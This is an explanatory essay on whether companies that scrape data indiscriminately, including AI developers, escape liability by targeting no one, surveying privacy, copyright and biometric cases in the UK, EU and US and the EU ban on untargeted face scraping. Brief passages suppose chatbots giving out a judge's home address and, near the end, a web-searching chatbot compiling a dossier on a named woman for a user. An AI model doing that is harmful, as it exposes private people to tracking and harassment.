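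Lloyd argued that each user's loss of control over their data was damage in itself, so the court could award everyone the same sum without hearing from any of them. The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected this in 2021 because the Data Protection Act 1998 required claimants to prove financial loss or distress caused by the breach. Even without that requirement, the court would have needed to know how much Google had tracked each person. A uniform award had to fit the least affected member of the class, who might have visited one relevant website once, and that person's claim was too trivial to justify damages.

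In *Prismall v. Google* (2024), Andrew Prismall instead sued for misuse of private information, because courts can award damages for loss of control in such claims. In 2015 the Royal Free hospital trust in London had passed the records of about 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, Google's AI company, which was developing an app to detect kidney injury. The Court of Appeal still stopped the case because Prismall couldn't show that every member of the class had a reasonable expectation of privacy in what DeepMind received. Some records held very little information, and some patients might have made their treatment public.

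If hospital records weren't enough to support this kind of claim, a claim over a web crawl looks hopeless. The least affected person in effect sets the value of everyone's claim, and in a web crawl that person might be someone whose name appears once on an office's staff page. The wider the collection, the more trivial that person's case becomes, which gives a company that selects nobody an unearned advantage.

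Someone who sues for herself is better off. *Farley v. Paymaster* (2025) concerned a pension administrator that had posted the annual statements of serving and former Sussex police officers to out-of-date addresses. More than 400 of them claimed compensation, though most couldn't show that anyone had opened the envelope. The High Court threw out nearly all the claims, but the Court of Appeal restored them. It held that an officer doesn't have to prove that a stranger read the statement, and that data protection law has no minimum level of seriousness. A well-founded fear of what might happen can be enough to claim compensation.

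The two sisters from the forum thread might rely on *Farley* if they had good reason to fear that a model would repeat their diagnoses, but a vague unease about AI would not be enough. Each sister would also have to bring her own evidence, and a lawyer would charge far more than the claim was worth. English law therefore recognises small harms but offers no cheap way to claim for them together.

### One hundred euros for loss of control

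Under Article 82 of the GDPR, anyone who suffers damage from a breach can claim compensation, even if it cost them no money. The Court of Justice of the EU first interpreted this right in *UI v. Österreichische Post* (2023). The Austrian postal service had used an algorithm to estimate people's political sympathies from their addresses and other details. One man learned that the algorithm had linked him with a party he disliked, and he claimed €1,000 because he felt upset and exposed, although the postal service hadn't passed the estimate to anyone.

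The judges held that a breach alone does not entitle anybody to money, so the man had to prove damage and show that the breach caused it. But they also held that national courts may not require the damage to reach any level of seriousness. Dilution is therefore a weaker defence than it was in *Lloyd*, because a claimant who proves she suffered some harm doesn't lose merely because it is slight.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further in November 2024, in a case about Facebook. In 2018 and 2019, unknown people had entered random phone numbers into Facebook's friend-finding tool and collected the profiles that matched. Data on some 533 million users turned up online in 2021, including the claimant's phone number, linked to his name and workplace. The court held that losing control of personal data, even briefly, can itself be damage. The claimant didn't have to prove that somebody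 had misused the data or that he was afraid. The judges indicated that about €100 would be a reasonable sum for loss of control alone.

About 6 million of the people in that leak were in Germany. At €100 each, the total would be:

6,000,000 × €100 = €600 million

Few of the people whose data was collected are likely to sue, and if one in a hundred did, the bill would be €6 million. Since 2023, the EU has required member states to let approved bodies bring collective claims, but each country can decide whether people have to sign up. Germany requires them to, while Dutch law can include residents automatically. Which system applies may matter more to a collector than the compensation per person.

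The same rate of €100 per person gives a rough idea of the stakes for training data. Hong and colleagues' midpoint estimate of 168,000 traceable CVs in CommonPool would come to €16.8 million if EU law covered all of those people, which it does not. For a dataset that named 50 million Europeans, the total would be €5 billion.

There are good reasons to doubt that a court would award compensation. The German claim was against Facebook, whose default settings had let strangers match phone numbers to people, not against whoever scraped the data. The numbers also hadn't been publicly visible before. The blogger gave up much of her control when she published her post, and a developer would argue that it took away none of what she had left. Her brother could answer that he never gave up any control, but he would probably have to show that he lost it through the crawl rather than through his sister's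 post. Both would first need to prove a breach of the GDPR, such as a failure to meet the conditions for legitimate interests.

The ruling is a greater threat to a company that exposes data than to one that trains on it. If a model started giving out private phone numbers, its developer's position would be much closer to Facebook's.

### Anthropic and the pirated books

*Bartz v. Anthropic* shows that a class of hundreds of thousands can recover a substantial sum from an AI developer without tracing any effect on a model. Three authors sued Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in August 2024. The company had downloaded millions of books from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror.

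In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that AI companies may train on books they have bought lawfully, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026), but he did not extend this to pirated copies. In July he certified a class for the piracy claims only, according to a passage from The Bookseller in drwebdomain.blog's *Media Roundup & Statements* (2025). The two sides settled a few weeks later for $1.5 billion.

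The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), dated 20 July, shows how a fixed list of 482,460 works made the class manageable. The class consists of the copyright owners of those works. Each listed book needed a standard identifying number and a timely registration with the US Copyright Office. The administrator could then look for the owners through publishers, authors' groups and commercial databases, and its notices apparently reached potential owners of 99.5% of the works. By April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3% of the works. Only 350 valid requests to leave the class arrived in time, covering 1,802 works.

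The payment is about $3,000 a work before costs and fees, four times the usual statutory minimum of $750. A 100,000-word novel is roughly one part in 75 million of a modern training set, if the set has 10 trillion tokens. The authors' injury was the unlicensed copy Anthropic had made of each book, so it would not have mattered that Claude would be no worse without any particular title.

Anthropic had not picked out any of the authors, but this did not help it. Downloading whole libraries gave it a catalogue of what it had taken, and the list was based on that catalogue. A crawl produces a list of web addresses, but no public register connects an address with the people mentioned on the page.

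The settlement excludes most of the people discussed here. The court refused several objectors' requests to add unregistered works, so blog posts could not qualify and even a book could be excluded. Class members gave up claims about past copying and training but kept any claims about Claude's output and about conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. The case also depended on piracy, and web pages that anyone can open are not pirated copies. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports several appeals against the approval.

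A legislature could give people in a crawl something similar by fixing a sum for each record, as Illinois does for face scans. It would also have to decide how to find them. Publishers, agents and a copyright office could pass the news on to authors, but the blogger's brother could hear only from his sister, who may have forgotten the post.

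## Fault without intent, and scale as an aggravating factor

Some laws require proof of fault as well as harm, and a company that collects data in bulk may deny fault by saying it had no interest in anyone in the data. But the intent these laws require, when they require it, is usually intent to do the forbidden act, whoever it affects. A burglar who tries every door on a street intends to steal, even though he hasn't picked out any of the residents.

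The "we targeted no one" defence is most useful when the forbidden act was a by-product of something else. Meta won a case about artists' names and licences on that basis in California in August 2026.

### Copyright details lost in conversion

Austin Beaulier is a professional 3D artist who publishes digital models on sites such as Sketchfab. His licences let anyone reuse the models on certain conditions, such as naming him. He also used Sketchfab's "NoAI" tag, a machine-readable mark that excludes a model from AI training. In his complaint, *Beaulier v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2026), he describes how artists' work commonly reaches AI companies. Researchers collect links to models on public sites and publish them as a dataset, which companies then use to find and download the files. Beaulier alleged that Meta had obtained his models this way, along with millions of others, and had lost his name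 and licence terms when it converted the files for training.

Beaulier sued Meta under the section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that Raw Story had used against OpenAI. Loeb & Loeb's *Beaulier v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) explains that the judge accepted most of his claim about removal. The tag and licence details were copyright management information, Meta had removed them, and it had grounds to know it was removing them. But the Act prohibits only intentional removal, and the judge thought the removal was closer to an unintended side effect. Meta had put every file through the same process to make it usable for training, much as a website might cut off a photographer's name by cropping pictures into thumbnails. A second claim failed because Meta had used the files internally without distributing them. The judge, Charles Breyer, gave Beaulier 21 days to amend his complaint, according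 to MLex's *Meta wins dismissal of AI training copyright suit, but amendment permitted* (2026).

The ruling follows the statute's wording, but it favours companies that work on a large scale. Someone who converts ten files by hand will notice that the authors' names are missing. A company that converts ten million files with one program can call their removal a side effect, even though it chose the program and could have kept the names in a separate file.

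Intent is easier to show if the company had a motive for removing the information. In March 2025 Vince Chhabria, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, let a group of authors pursue a similar claim against Meta over its training on their books. He called it a close call, but found they had plausibly alleged that Meta removed the copyright information to hide its training on copyrighted work. Meta had no more interest in any particular author than it had in Beaulier, so the ruling depended on why it removed the information. The authors lost this claim in June, in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, because Chhabria had by then held that the copying was fair use.

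These cases put developers in a slightly awkward position, because European regulators encourage them to remove names from training text. A developer that masks the Lyon blogger's name does so intentionally, but it would break the American statute only if it also knew, or had reason to know, that the removal would help or hide copyright infringement. That seems unlikely if it masks every name to protect people's privacy.

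### Daniel's Law and the ten-day deadline

Two weeks before Breyer's ruling became public, New Jersey's highest court held that a company can owe damages under Daniel's Law without fault. Judge Bartle had interpreted the law as requiring negligence, partly because he thought liability without fault would probably be unconstitutional. He gave the example of a company that misses the deadline for removing an address because of a natural disaster. The data companies appealed, and the Third Circuit asked the state court what the statute required.

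In *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* (2026), the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously held that claimants under Daniel's Law need not prove any mental state to recover actual damages, which are at least $1,000 per violation. The statute requires "willful or reckless disregard of the law" for punitive damages, so Justice Fabiana Pierre-Louis, writing for the court, inferred that legislators had deliberately left such wording out of the rule on actual damages. According to Wildstein's *N.J. Supreme Court says Daniel's Law imposes liability without proof of fault* (2026), the original 2020 version contained "reasonable person" wording similar to a negligence test, which legislators deleted in 2022.

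A company becomes liable only if it is still disclosing someone's address or unlisted phone number ten business days after receiving a request to stop. By then it knows the person's name, so it doesn't matter whether it was interested in that person when it collected the data. This is quite a good way to regulate bulk collection, because the company doesn't have to find every protected address in advance. The drawback is that people have to know which companies to write to. Atlas, the lead claimant, sells a service that suggests which companies to contact and supplies templates for the requests, and more than 19,000 people have assigned their claims to it.

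Suppose a judge sent such a request to a chatbot developer because the chatbot had given out her home address. If the law applied to chatbots, the developer would have ten business days to stop the chatbot from doing so again. The developer couldn't retrain a large model in that time, but it could block the address in the chatbot's answers. If the block failed, the developer could still have to pay actual damages, despite its good intentions.

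The Third Circuit still has to decide whether Daniel's Law breaches the First Amendment, however. Experts quoted in Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say* thought the law would probably not survive because the state court had found that it has no mental-state requirement. In September the Third Circuit refused to pause the exchange of evidence while it considered the challenge, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal*.

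On 27 October 2026 the Fourth Circuit struck down West Virginia's version. *Court strikes down West Virginia law* (Smalley, 2026) reports that officials there could sue without first alerting the company. The trial judge had found that the law lacked "any mechanism, such as a notice requirement or knowledge element" that would have narrowed it (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025). New Jersey's law does require notice, which gives the state its best chance of a different result. Legislators who want to make fault irrelevant may therefore have to require that companies be warned first, at least when a law restricts publishing true information.

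### Higher damages in Illinois and fines in Europe

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent breach and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, so proof of intent affects the amount a company owes more than whether it is liable. If Clearview held the faces of all 12.7 million Illinois residents, the theoretical total at the higher rate would be $63.5 billion.

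A company can owe the higher sum even if it doesn't care whom it measures. The railway company BNSF required lorry drivers to scan their fingerprints at the gates of its Illinois yards. In 2022 a federal jury found that it had broken the Act recklessly or intentionally 45,600 times, once for each driver in the class, and the judge awarded $228 million. He later set the award aside because damages under the Act are discretionary, and the company settled for $75 million. Nobody suggested that BNSF was interested in any particular driver. Clearview also measures faces deliberately, so it could contest recklessness only by arguing that it reasonably thought the Act didn't apply.

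European regulators can't fine a company for breaking the GDPR unless it did so intentionally or negligently. The Court of Justice of the EU established this in December 2023, in a case about the German property company Deutsche Wohnen, which the Berlin regulator had fined about €14.5 million for keeping tenants' data too long. But a company is at fault even if it didn't realise that it was breaking the GDPR, as long as it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement. The regulator doesn't have to show that managers knew about the breach.

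A developer can't easily claim that it was unaware of collecting personal data when its own help pages mention it. It can more plausibly argue that it didn't know it was doing anything unlawful, because the law on scraping is unsettled. A developer that followed CNIL's guidance on legitimate interests and later lost in court might fairly deny negligence, but one that crawled children's websites without considering whether this was lawful could not. Regulators can order a company to stop using data or delete it even if the company was not at fault.

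The size of a crawl can increase the fine. Under Article 83 of the GDPR, regulators must consider how many people a violation affected and how much damage they suffered, as well as whether the company acted intentionally or negligently. A developer that denies any interest in individuals might persuade a regulator that its violation was merely negligent. But if it says it copied everybody's data, it also gives the regulator a reason to increase the fine.

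Compensation works differently. In another judgment that December, the Court of Justice held that a controller is presumed to be at fault unless it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage, and that the seriousness of the fault does not affect the amount of compensation. If the Lyon blogger's brother could prove a breach and an injury, he would not have to prove the developer's state of mind.

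### The EU ban on untargeted face scraping

The EU's AI Act makes collecting without selection part of an offence. Article 5(1)(e) prohibits AI systems that build or enlarge a face recognition database by "untargeted scraping" of pictures from websites or CCTV. The ban covers selling such a system, putting it into service for this purpose and using it. It has applied since February 2025, and companies can face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

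The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published that month, compare untargeted scraping to a vacuum cleaner that absorbs as much as possible without focusing on a particular person or group. Obeying robots.txt doesn't make a scraper targeted. The guidelines do not bind courts, but their main example, a company that scrapes faces from social media for its clients to search, closely resembles Clearview.

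The AI Act uses "untargeted" differently from the EDPB's 2026 guidelines on web scraping, which count a crawl limited to one language or domain as targeted. Scraping every face from Turkish websites would therefore be targeted under the EDPB's guidelines, but probably not under the AI Act, because the scraper still wouldn't be looking for particular people. The European Commission also anticipates that a company might scrape one group after another. The ban applies if the result is functionally the same as scraping everyone from the outset.

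The ban does not cover scraping the faces of specific people or a predefined group. The Commission's examples are sympathetic, such as searching for one criminal or for victims in traffickers' advertisements. But the same exclusion would cover a company that built a recognition database from every available picture of one journalist, or of the members of a small political group. Being in that database would probably be worse for those people than being among the billions of faces in Clearview's.

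The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says that targeted scraping is lawful only in some cases. A police force would have to show that the scraping was strictly necessary and proportionate, and a private company would have to satisfy the GDPR, which normally prohibits using face measurements to identify people. The legislators seem to have reserved an outright ban for a practice they thought nobody could justify, and left regulators to judge the rest case by case. This division is reasonable, though it gives the journalist less certainty than a general ban would.

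The Commission also treats a system as targeted if it receives a photograph and then searches the internet for that face. In practice, a service can hardly examine billions of pages after each upload, so it needs an index it built earlier. If it used AI to build that index by scraping everyone's faces, the ban should apply to the index even though each search concerns one person.

The ban doesn't cover most model training. It doesn't apply to text or voice samples, or to collections of faces for training or testing models if nobody identifies the people in them. The Commission gives the example of a model that generates pictures of fictitious people. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that copyright and data protection law may still apply to collecting faces for such a model.

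It is less clear whether a public image dataset counts as a facial recognition database. The Commission says that a database can count even if it isn't intended solely for facial recognition, as long as people can use it for that. It also says that a collection not used to recognise anyone is out of scope. CommonPool includes the coordinates of faces but no vectors for matching them, so on its own it probably isn't a facial recognition database. A company that downloaded the images and computed the vectors would be much closer to creating one.

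The ban also has gaps that help Clearview. It does not apply to databases that existed before February 2025 unless their owners keep expanding them with AI-enabled untargeted scraping, although the GDPR still applies. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that it is unclear whether European police may use a database created outside the EU.

### Bulk surveillance by states

Recital 43 of the AI Act justifies the ban partly by the "feeling of mass surveillance" that scraping faces creates. This reasoning originated in cases about governments. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the United Kingdom for keeping the DNA and fingerprints of people suspected but not convicted of crimes. The judges objected that the power was blanket and indiscriminate.

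The Court of Justice of the EU applied similar reasoning to telephone and internet records in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). An EU directive required companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said, for between six months and two years. The judges struck the directive down, partly because it affected "practically the entire European population", including people with no link to serious crime. The lack of targeting, which a government might have offered as a defence, therefore counted against the directive. The judges also thought people might feel under constant surveillance if companies kept these records without telling them.

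The Court refined this in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case privacy groups brought against French and Belgian rules. Governments may not require general and indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data to fight crime, but they may require it for a limited time, subject to independent review, when they face a serious threat to national security. To fight serious crime, they may instead order retention for particular categories of people or places, chosen on objective and non-discriminatory grounds. The Court therefore preferred targeted retention, which requires a government to say whom it is interested in and why, to indiscriminate retention.

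*Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021) is more favourable to collectors. After Edward Snowden's disclosures showed that British intelligence intercepted communications in bulk, several organisations and individuals complained to the European Court of Human Rights. Its judges did not consider bulk interception always unlawful. In their view, the intrusion was not particularly significant when a state intercepted messages and immediately discarded some of them, but it grew at each later stage, from automated searches to analysts reading and using selected messages. They still ruled against the United Kingdom because its safeguards were too weak. Among other failings, nobody independent of the government authorised the interception, and staff could search for identifiable people without prior internal approval.

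These rulings concern the powers of states, which can arrest people, so they don't apply directly to a company that scrapes the web. They also depend on what the data can reveal. Location records show where almost everyone sleeps, works and worships, whereas a crawl contains whatever people happened to publish. In a second *La Quadrature du Net* judgment in 2024, the Court of Justice held that general retention of IP addresses need not be a serious intrusion if companies keep them separate from other data, so that nobody can draw precise conclusions from them about someone's private life.

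A face database does allow such conclusions, because a client can start with a stranger's photograph and find where else the face appears. Clearview also controls the whole process, from the first copy to the search results. A language-model developer that never compiles information about individuals can fairly argue that it stops at the stage the Strasbourg judges considered least intrusive. But it keeps and uses the text, which goes further than intercepting a message and discarding it.

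### How volume can make data more sensitive

The Canadian privacy commissioners regarded Clearview's data as more sensitive because the company had collected so much of it indiscriminately. Their reasoning is not obvious, since a photograph of a woman at a wedding reveals the same things about her whether Clearview holds ten other photographs or 30 billion.

This is because a search engine becomes more useful as it covers more people and more of their pictures. A stranger who photographs the woman on a train will almost certainly find no match in a database of ten photographs, but in one of 30 billion he may find pictures from the wedding, her employer's staff page and her running club, since each picture can now lead to the others. In the British Columbia case, the Court of Appeal quoted a similar observation from the Supreme Court of Canada, that the internet has given the companies that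 hold people's data "immense informational power". The Supreme Court's case was about IP addresses, which reveal little until somebody connects them with other records.

This reasoning applies only partly to training text. The fact that a woman's sister has diabetes doesn't become more revealing because the same dataset contains a million recipes. It could become more revealing if the dataset also contained the sister's workplace and home town, and a model could connect them when asked. A regulator that relied on volume would need evidence that the model made such connections, because the size of the dataset alone doesn't establish that.

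### Foreseen effects

Solove and Hartzog's *The Great Scrape* (2025) is the broadest academic criticism of bulk collection. They argue that scraping personal data conflicts with nearly every principle underlying privacy law, including consent, transparency and limits on reuse. In their view, scrapers have escaped accountability mainly by acting as though anything public were free to take. They also stress how much easier scraping makes it to collect information. Anyone could always have copied a post about a fishing boat by hand, but not billions of pages. They propose that the law treat scraping personal data as surveillance and require a legitimate basis for it.

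A further objection is about the word "incidentally". A collector may not know in advance which pages contain someone's diagnosis, but it can be certain that some do. At the rate that Minamoto and colleagues found in Japanese web texts (1,216 in 2.61 million), and treating the texts as independent, the chance that a random sample of 10,000 contains at least one such text is:

1 − (1 − 1,216 ÷ 2,610,000)^10,000 ≈ 99%

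A crawl of billions of pages will almost certainly collect some people's medical details. Unlike a driver who accidentally hits a pedestrian, a company that repeats the process knowing this has accepted that result in order to do what it wants.

The law sometimes treats near-certain results as intended. In English murder cases, a jury may find that a defendant intended to kill or seriously injure someone if he knew that his act was virtually certain to do so, even if that wasn't his purpose. Breyer's ruling shows that American copyright law can be more forgiving, since Meta had grounds to know that it was removing the artists' details and still did not remove them "intentionally".

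Philosophers have long debated whether causing harm on purpose is worse than causing it as a foreseen side effect. Those who think it is worse often appeal to the doctrine of double effect, which permits some harms as side effects that would be wrong to cause deliberately, provided the good is proportionate to the harm. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer added that people must also try to reduce the harm and accept some burden themselves to do it. By that standard, a developer could excuse failing to remove some diagnoses if it had filtered for them, but it would have trouble doing so if it had never tried.

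However, foresight does not show that collecting the data was wrong. A librarian who archives local newspapers also knows that some of them mention people's illnesses. A collector who foresaw the result cannot call it bad luck, but a critic still has to explain what is wrong with it.

### The comparison with search engines

The best reply is that untargeted collection does less to each person. A private detective who reads everything a woman has posted learns about her life. A training program that processes the same posts among billions of pages adjusts numbers in a model, and nobody need learn anything about her. Untargeted collection can also be fairer, because it doesn't single out a religious minority or a government's critics.

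Search engines have copied pages about nearly everyone since the 1990s, including pages that contain sensitive facts. They also let anybody search for a name, which a general training set normally does not. The Court of Justice did not outlaw them in *GC v. Google*. If the law accepts search engines, a developer can ask why it should be stricter with a company that collects the same pages but makes it harder to look people up.

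Solove and Hartzog partly agree, writing that a complete ban on scraping would be undesirable because it would damage web search, journalism and research. But they point out that many websites and people welcome search crawlers because they want others to find them. They say scraping for other purposes "exclusively benefits the scrapers".

That is too strong, because people also benefit from chatbots, including some whose posts helped train them. The exchange also doesn't always benefit the people a search engine indexes. The blogger may want visitors, but her brother gains nothing when a search for his name brings up her post. Search engines have a clearer advantage when the blogger deletes her post, because they eventually drop the link, while a trained model keeps what it learned.

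For a face search engine, the critics have the better argument. Clearview targets no individual when it collects photos, but its clients can use the database to single someone out because it collects faces indiscriminately. It intrudes little on people no client ever searches for, but people have no way to know whether they are in that group. The comparison with ordinary search is also weak, because someone who searches for a name already knows it, whereas Clearview can help identify a stranger in the street.

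The reply works much better for a language model trained on general text. If the developer removes obvious personal details and the model doesn't repeat the rest, the effect on any one person is probably slight, and treating the developer like Clearview would be excessive. The reply is weaker if the developer skips filters it could afford, and it fails for anyone whose phone number or diagnosis the model gives out. Similarly, the reply is strong for an image generator that draws invented faces, but weak if a user can type a private person's name and get a recognisable portrait.

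Chatbots that search the web make it harder to distinguish bulk collection from targeting. A user can give one a woman's name and ask for everything about her, and it may find her posts, her employer and her running club, then arrange them by date. The developer may have trained the model without any interest in her, but that doesn't answer a complaint about the dossier, because the user chose her as a target and the chatbot found and compiled the information.
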